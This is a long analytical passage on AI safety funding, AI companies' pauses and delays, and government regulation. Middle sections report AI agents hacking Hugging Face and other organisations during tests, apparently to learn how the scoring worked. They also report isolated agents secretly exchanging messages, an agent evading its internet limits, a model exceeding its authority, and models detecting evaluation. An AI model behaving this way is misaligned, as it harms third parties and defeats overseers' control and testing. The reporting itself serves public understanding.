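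Dramatic claims can make these communities less credible to outsiders. GZERO Media finds Coxon's description of how AI might end humanity vague, and suggests that people who talk about p(doom) should warn about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. It accepts that those dangers are serious and wants an international body to govern AI, so the talk of extinction put off a commentator who already agreed with much of the policy. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* similarly tells bond investors that inflation and government borrowing deserve their attention first.

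### The costs of ignoring AI

Someone who finds predictions of extinction absurd may also dismiss everything else about AI, including changes to their own work. The Mint column describes how uneven these changes are. AI can now produce new mathematics, while the author's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a transfer of funds. But AI companies need revenue, and Anthropic has launched a venture that places its engineers inside other businesses. The author expects some banks to have far better chatbots soon, which would press the rest to follow, and concludes that society is not ready.

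A customer-service worker at such a bank might have little warning. Some preparations are useful even if the job survives, such as learning to use the new tools or keeping several months' expenses in an easy-access account. Money locked in a pension would not help with a sudden loss of wages, so a worker who expects disruption may want to save as much as before but keep more of those savings accessible.

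The break-even formula is easier to use here than for extinction, because the costs are familiar. Suppose losing a job would cost someone $30,000, and a $2,000 course would halve that loss. The course is worth taking if the chance of losing the job exceeds 2,000/(0.5 × 30,000), or about 13 percent. The least certain input is again the effectiveness of the precaution, since a course chosen in a hurry may teach skills that AI soon acquires too.

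## Where research money and staff go

The main donors expect to give about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly three times what they gave in 2025. The money pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, for tests of dangerous abilities, for computer security and for training people to do this work. Some people in the field still say it is underfunded, while critics outside it think it takes money from work on harms that AI already causes.

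### What donors give

The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform last updated on 1 November. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses based on public statements.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Origin of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own announcement |
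| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" this sum, including to other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A job advertisement from August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round of grants |
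| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total and should supply 54 percent in 2026. Its report *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. These cover technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training people ("fieldbuilding"). Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of the public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. But the public database omits some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

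The totals probably overstate what researchers spend in a year. Coefficient counts commitments, some of which last several years. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grants across all its programmes by late September, but had paid out less than $200 million.

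Some money also appears twice, because funders give to each other. Coefficient granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Adding what research groups receive would count more money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one such group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which are already in the table.

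### What governments and companies spend

Public spending is harder to total. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project, which Manifund puts at over £27 million. Part of that comes from donors and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the figure excludes the institute's own staff and testing. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

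The largest gap in the figures is AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks, but that description is too imprecise to include in a total.

Even a precise percentage can be misleading. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate this. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the computing in the last year. All of Fortune's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 percent. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said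 the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing to safety work across the company. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported this as up to 20 percent, a much weaker promise that a company could keep by providing 1 percent.

### The comparison with capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Donors' expected $1.85 billion is about one dollar for every $390 of that sum. The ratio shows that safety philanthropy is tiny next to the industry it studies, but it compares two very different kinds of spending:

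- Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years and also run ordinary cloud services, while grants mostly pay for a few years of salaries and computing.
- The four companies' spending leaves out what other developers pay for their own equipment, and the donors' total leaves out safety research at every company.
- Safety researchers use some of the same data centres, so part of the $725 billion supports their work.

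The second omission could change the ratio greatly. If companies spent another $5 billion on safety research, the ratio would be one to about 106. A ratio of research budgets would be more informative, because it would compare the people and computing used to make AI safer with those used to make it more capable. It still would not show how much to spend because, as in the economic models, the best amount depends on how much risk another dollar removes.

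### Computing and staff moved to safety

Several companies said in 2026 that they had moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August, when it also paused some training. The claim that it moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing from training new models to safety remains unconfirmed.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI says detectors inspect a model's internal activity with every word or part of a word it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas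 de alineación* explains that the figure is not 20 percent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although the article's headline suggests that it is. If the monitored work took up a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring it would require another 5 percent of the total.

OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the company bears the cost. Monitoring also differs from research, because it may catch a model that misbehaves today, but no one learns from monitoring alone how to build one that behaves better.

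Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort began in early April, before the security incidents of the summer, because Anthropic thought its latest model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

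On 30 November, Anthropic announced a second transfer of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run models.

The April transfer mostly delayed new features for customers, while the November one takes people from making models more capable. In Gan's model of computing power, it was usually better to take resources for safety from customers first, but engineers who build products may not be able to do alignment research. Much of the work in both transfers was security, which protects a model from theft but doesn't change how it behaves.

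Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that Anthropic is the only source for both its original training schedule and the delay to it. Staffing claims are also hard to check because the company decides what counts as safety work. Independent reviewers with access to internal records could help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its employees. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work. A company can therefore move staff to safety and still develop AI faster than before.

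### Whether safety research is starved

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* argues that the field receives less than a thousandth of the money it should (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, though Coefficient alone reports more than that for the year. It compares this with the $290 billion or more that the United States should spend each year, based on Jones's model.

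The gap falls to a factor of about 160 when measured against donors' expected giving in 2026. But Jones's model appears to overstate the best amount to spend, judging by its treatment of costs. Shulman and Thornley's proposed American budget for AI safety averages at most $1 billion a year, and donors worldwide already expect to give more than that. Private grants may not replace the government programmes they proposed, but the comparison shows that the size of the shortfall depends mostly on the benchmark used.

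A more direct test is whether good projects fail for lack of money, and small projects have some grounds for complaint. In 2026, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in funding. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years supported individual researchers and new organisations, gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. BlueDot has since filled part of the gap with more than 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000, nearly all of them made in 2026.

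Established organisations are in a much better position. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, and says its main limit is its own staff's time. Twelve days after first speaking with the founder, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, although it still expects to refuse some good proposals. "Starved" was a fair description of parts of the field in 2025, but it fits the largest research groups poorly now.

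The field could quickly run short of money again because a few people provide so much of it. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient's main funders, and Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

### Whether it crowds out other work

The distraction argument also applies to budgets, which the experiments on readers' opinions did not measure. Donors who fear extinction might give less to everything else. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose over 50 percent that year, and Manifund puts the total above $1 billion. If the total was exactly $1 billion and the growth exactly 50 percent, AI safety's share rose from about 25 to 35 percent, but giving to all other causes also grew, from about $500 million to $650 million.

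Global health has continued to receive funding. GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives in poor countries, announced that Coefficient had increased its support and would set aside $175 million in 2026. When Coefficient invests in a company working on AI or biosecurity, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for malaria nets, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. The foundation says Coefficient expects to have made several hundred million dollars' worth of these investments by the end of 2027, though the shares may end up being worth more or less.

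According to these records, one large donor did not cut other causes to pay for AI safety, though it might otherwise have given more to global health. The records are little evidence for or against the complaint by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, which concerned inequality and lost freedom rather than malaria. To test that complaint, researchers would need to track the funders of work on biased or intrusive AI and see whether they switched to funding work on existential risk.

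Publication counts could help show whether work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on bias, but a falling share of papers on bias would not prove that it does. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers on bias and 100 on catastrophic risk in one year, and 2,000 and 600 a few years later. The share on bias falls from 91 to 77 percent even though the number of papers on bias doubles. It would be evidence of crowding out if the number of papers on bias grew more slowly in the universities or countries where money for catastrophic risk arrived first.

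Some grants serve both purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers both AI's effects on young people and the safety of models, and better computer security also protects people from ordinary criminals. Competition for researchers may be a bigger problem than competition for money. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who change careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. Researchers who accept have less time for other work, and grant totals do not measure what they gave up.

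### Whether concern sped up AI

People who feared advanced AI helped create the companies that now compete to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, regarded AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Jaan Tallinn, who now funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, was an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control the technology. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety.

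Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company argues, it is better for developers focused on safety to be among the leaders. Amodei adds that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He hopes a careful company can succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

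Some safety research requires advanced models. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger's team plan to train a version of Anthropic's model Claude to deceive its users, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs access to a capable model, but that does not show that the researchers' employer has to compete in selling one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but thinks that a company known for safety makes building AI look acceptable for everyone. Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but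 agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

Anthropic has brought money and talent into the race to build advanced AI. Its stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, about 44 times what donors expect to give to AI safety that year. Safety funding has also become tied to the industry's success, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

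It matters how much of this would have happened anyway. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made its models better, safer, or both. Google had the money and researchers to continue without either company.

Even if concern did speed up AI, the effect on risk depends on how much safer the concerned companies made it. Suppose that without a safety-minded company, AI would arrive with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research before then cuts the risk by a tenth. The company's example also cuts the risk by a tenth, but its competition brings AI forward by a year. The two effects cancel, leaving the risk at 10 percent. If the company brings AI forward by only three months, the risk falls to about 9.2 percent, and if it does so by two years, the risk rises to about 11.1 percent. Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about how much the company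 has sped up AI and how much safer it has made it. Neither effect can be measured, because no one can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

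## What caution and inattention have cost AI companies

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to train or release, and they have made mistakes through both caution and inattention. They have held back models that turned out to be fairly harmless. In 2026 several also failed to stop AI agents from breaking into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Holding back GPT-2

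In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online, so it first published only a small version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

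Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was ridiculous. Some joked that the company should rename itself ClosedAI, and Yann LeCun asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might also spread fake news. Others complained that OpenAI was winning publicity with a claim outsiders could not check. In August 2019 two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing.

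The delay kept the full model from outside researchers for up to nine months, and OpenAI lost some credibility because of it. When OpenAI released the model, it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size.

Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a new model dangerous, and they are right about GPT-2 itself. Anyone has been able to download it since 2019, and it caused no known disaster. Defenders of OpenAI's decision to delay the full release reply that the company was also practising for the release of stronger models, and developers now often give a new model to a limited group first. Later systems did help people fill websites with false stories and write convincing fraudulent messages, so OpenAI's warning was a fairly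 good forecast of real dangers that appeared several years later.

Anthropic had a shorter false alarm in February 2025. Its safety staff warned Dario Amodei, who had helped create GPT-2 at OpenAI, that the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic could settle the question quickly because it had a test for the danger, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had no comparable way to find out whether people would use a text generator to flood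 the internet with lies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei writes that nobody had asked them to attack such targets and that the attacks had nothing to do with their assigned task.

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* puts Hugging Face's discovery about a week before 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report dates its own discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

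In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that the same thing could happen with stronger models. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR's findings support his description of how the agents behaved, but they do not show how quickly such agents will become that capable or whether developers will have corrected the behaviour by then.

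Other companies soon reported break-ins by their own models. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a similar case, which KTVU lists under 5 August. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

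The delays mattered because the earlier cases could have served as warnings. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its first case in April, or Google its own in May, OpenAI would have had weeks to check how well it had isolated its agents, though it might have ignored the warning. Anthropic already had the evidence in its records and only had to look for it. Reviewing old test runs costs very little compared with halting training.

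### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI also lost training time because of the incident. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new leading model.

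On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a much broader pause, covering all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. This sequence comes from the Press Trust of India's description of OpenAI's report, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had better safeguards.

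On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. On the same day the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI agents it had identified before.

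The August pause evidently did not solve the problem, since another agent evaded its restrictions less than four weeks after the largest run restarted. But a company that watches its agents more closely will also catch more evasions, so the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether safety has improved.

The cost of shelving a model is at least partly observable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI entered the autumn without the model it had planned to launch next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic clearly had the best product and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next models appeared. He was guessing about models that nobody outside the companies had used, but OpenAI can count the customers it lost in those months.

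Nobody can count the break-ins that GPT-6.1 Astra would have committed, because it was not released to customers. If no disaster happens, people will not be able to tell whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the same model. OpenAI can compare how often the shelved model exceeds its authority in tests before and after a correction, but the results are less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic told investors that its own models may recognise when they are under evaluation, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

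### The price of falling behind

A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic's safety policy is an example of how that pressure can change a company's commitments. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready.

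Anthropic had already relaxed one part of its safety policy by May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the original policy promised to define each level of danger before the company reached the level below it. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without having published the detailed warning signs for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and the company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

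A larger change took effect on 24 February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for this condition is that a pause by one of several equal competitors may barely delay dangerous AI, while moving customers, researchers and influence to companies that take less care. The case against it is that the condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The new pledge may therefore almost never apply, unless a few weeks counts as "significant".

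Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells stock to the public, contains some evidence of what a late model costs. Anthropic wrote that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about four months, so a six-week delay uses up about a third of that lead.

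Anthropic's customers can also leave easily. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied almost a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025 and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. The company must pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers over the coming years, regardless of how well its models sell.

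Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145 to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. He also mentions concerns about how one model retained data, and a possible seasonal dip. The slowdown did not follow a pause, but it suggests that revenue responds quickly when a rival has the better product.

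Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Most of this would continue if a new model were delayed, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. If the new model would raise revenue by 25%, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic roughly $1.9 billion, plus any revenue lost from customers who switch and never return. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

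Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Suppose it costs $2 billion and reduces the probability of Amodei's botnet by a tenth, and that the botnet would do $300 billion of damage. By the break-even formula, the delay is worth its cost if the probability of the botnet exceeds 2/(0.1 × 300), or about 7 percent. If Anthropic would bear only $20 billion of the damage, its threshold is 2/(0.1 × 20), or 100 percent, so it would never choose the delay if it considered only its own losses.

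The assumed effect of one company's delay is generous, though. If the delay reduced the probability by only a hundredth, because other developers carried on, the threshold for society would rise to 67 percent. But society loses less than $2 billion, because some of the revenue Anthropic forgoes goes to its competitors.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building the model. He explained why in two essays, the first published on 12 September.

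The September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misbehaving agents can do. Amodei proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and pace, and governments to seek an agreement that includes China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that companies should start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly.

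Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models make much better subjects, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for preferring a late pause to an early one. A six-week delay is a small part of the time Amodei wants, since Anthropic would need almost nine of them to gain a year.

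Amodei presented the delay as a way to hold the company to a higher standard, and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. No particular incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, besides reassigning staff during the delay, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

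Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller projects in such research continue and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The delay to Anthropic's next product may therefore be shorter than six weeks, and the cost lower than the estimate above.

Mowshowitz welcomed the promise of embedded evaluators but complains that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks how Amodei would know that it was time to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He does not specify what evidence would change his mind, so even the best-placed evaluator would find it difficult to check whether Anthropic was keeping that promise.

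Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI, so investors probably did not see the delay as a disaster. But the rise does not show that the market rewards caution. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that the shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and were already recovering. They had gained about 24 percent by the last close before the announcement. At the valuation Profile.ru gives, the rise on 30 November added about $260 billion to the company's value, far too much to be explained by a delay whose direct cost is probably a few billion dollars.

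A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show they could manage the risks of one level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman also wanted common rules for the industry, since a careful company would otherwise lose to careless ones. Unlike Amodei, they did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

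### Whether the pauses serve the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when their leaders began calling for restraint. According to Dagens PS, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings might be "PR and marketing". A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Albergotti, who reported the accusation for Semafor, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincerely concerned. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that interpretations of Amodei's first essay ranged from a ploy before the share sale to a proposal that was nowhere near enough.

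The suspicion gained support when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after that essay. The company explained that its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This is consistent with Amodei's earlier statement that pacing did not mean halting progress. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it exempted the model the company was ready to sell.

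Some pauses make sense on commercial grounds alone. Business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI had good reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales and lawsuits. A delay before release can also be much cheaper than a recall. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors it might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense".

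Companies also have a common interest in preventing accidents. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation. Each company therefore benefits when the others are careful, but bears the full burden of its own precautions. This gives a leading company a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, whether or not the danger is real.

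Leading AI companies would lose less by slowing down together than by slowing down alone. Amodei says openly that a coordinated slowdown would let developers spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage. It might also preserve the leaders' position against smaller competitors. His call for coordination is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay, which Anthropic began without a matching commitment from anyone else. Wang and Soni had reported in September that some analysts expected no leading company to slow down while its rivals could benefit, but Anthropic slowed down slightly two months later.

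The prospectus is hard for either side to use as evidence. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages to risks, roughly twice as many as SpaceX had. That length proves little, though it might look like advertising the power of its technology, because lawyers write such passages to protect a company from shareholders who later claim that nobody warned them. Mowshowitz, who read the version filed in October, thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did tell investors that its precautions might slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors and that the return on its safety spending was uncertain. That September, it had disclosed that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

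According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal for legal limits on the same process. The founders can resist pressure from shareholders because a single special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. This lets them sacrifice revenue for safety, but it also lets them abandon a delay without asking anyone.

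January will test Anthropic's motives better than the announcement did. If its own evaluators find the safeguards inadequate and a competitor has released a stronger model by then, extending the delay would be expensive. Starting the training run on schedule anyway would suggest that the company was willing to delay six weeks for safety but not much longer.

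## How governments have weighed the two errors

A government can make every developer slow down at once, so that no company loses customers by being the careful one. But a bad rule also binds every developer, so a government's mistakes have wider effects than a single company's. So far, most governments have funded efforts to gather information and accepted voluntary promises, and have avoided or postponed rules that would hold back a product.

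### The 2023 letters and the first summit

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Lazar and colleagues criticised followed two months later. The signatories of both clearly feared an ignored warning more than a false alarm, but no government imposed a pause.

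In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it put no duties on companies. A week earlier Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had argued against rushing to regulate something that nobody yet fully understood. Britain founded a public institute to test models, and the governments commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. This choice to study first and act later imposed little burden, but it didn't oblige anyone to act on the findings.

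### California's veto

California came much closer to a binding rule. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

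OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Other opponents argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, because a company cannot control what others do with weights it has published. Supporters answered that the bill exempted nearly all startups and mostly required tests that the largest companies had already promised to run. Both sides were guessing, since no company had operated under such a law.

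Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. He argued that small specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might create a false sense of security, while large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He was worried about both errors, since the first concern supports a wider law and the second a narrower one. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

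Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits the earlier bill's annual audits and shutdown requirement.

### Paris and Brussels

By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments had become more afraid of missing out on AI than of AI itself. The hosts called it an "Action" summit, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain objected partly because the text did too little on national security, so its refusal is poor evidence of complacency.

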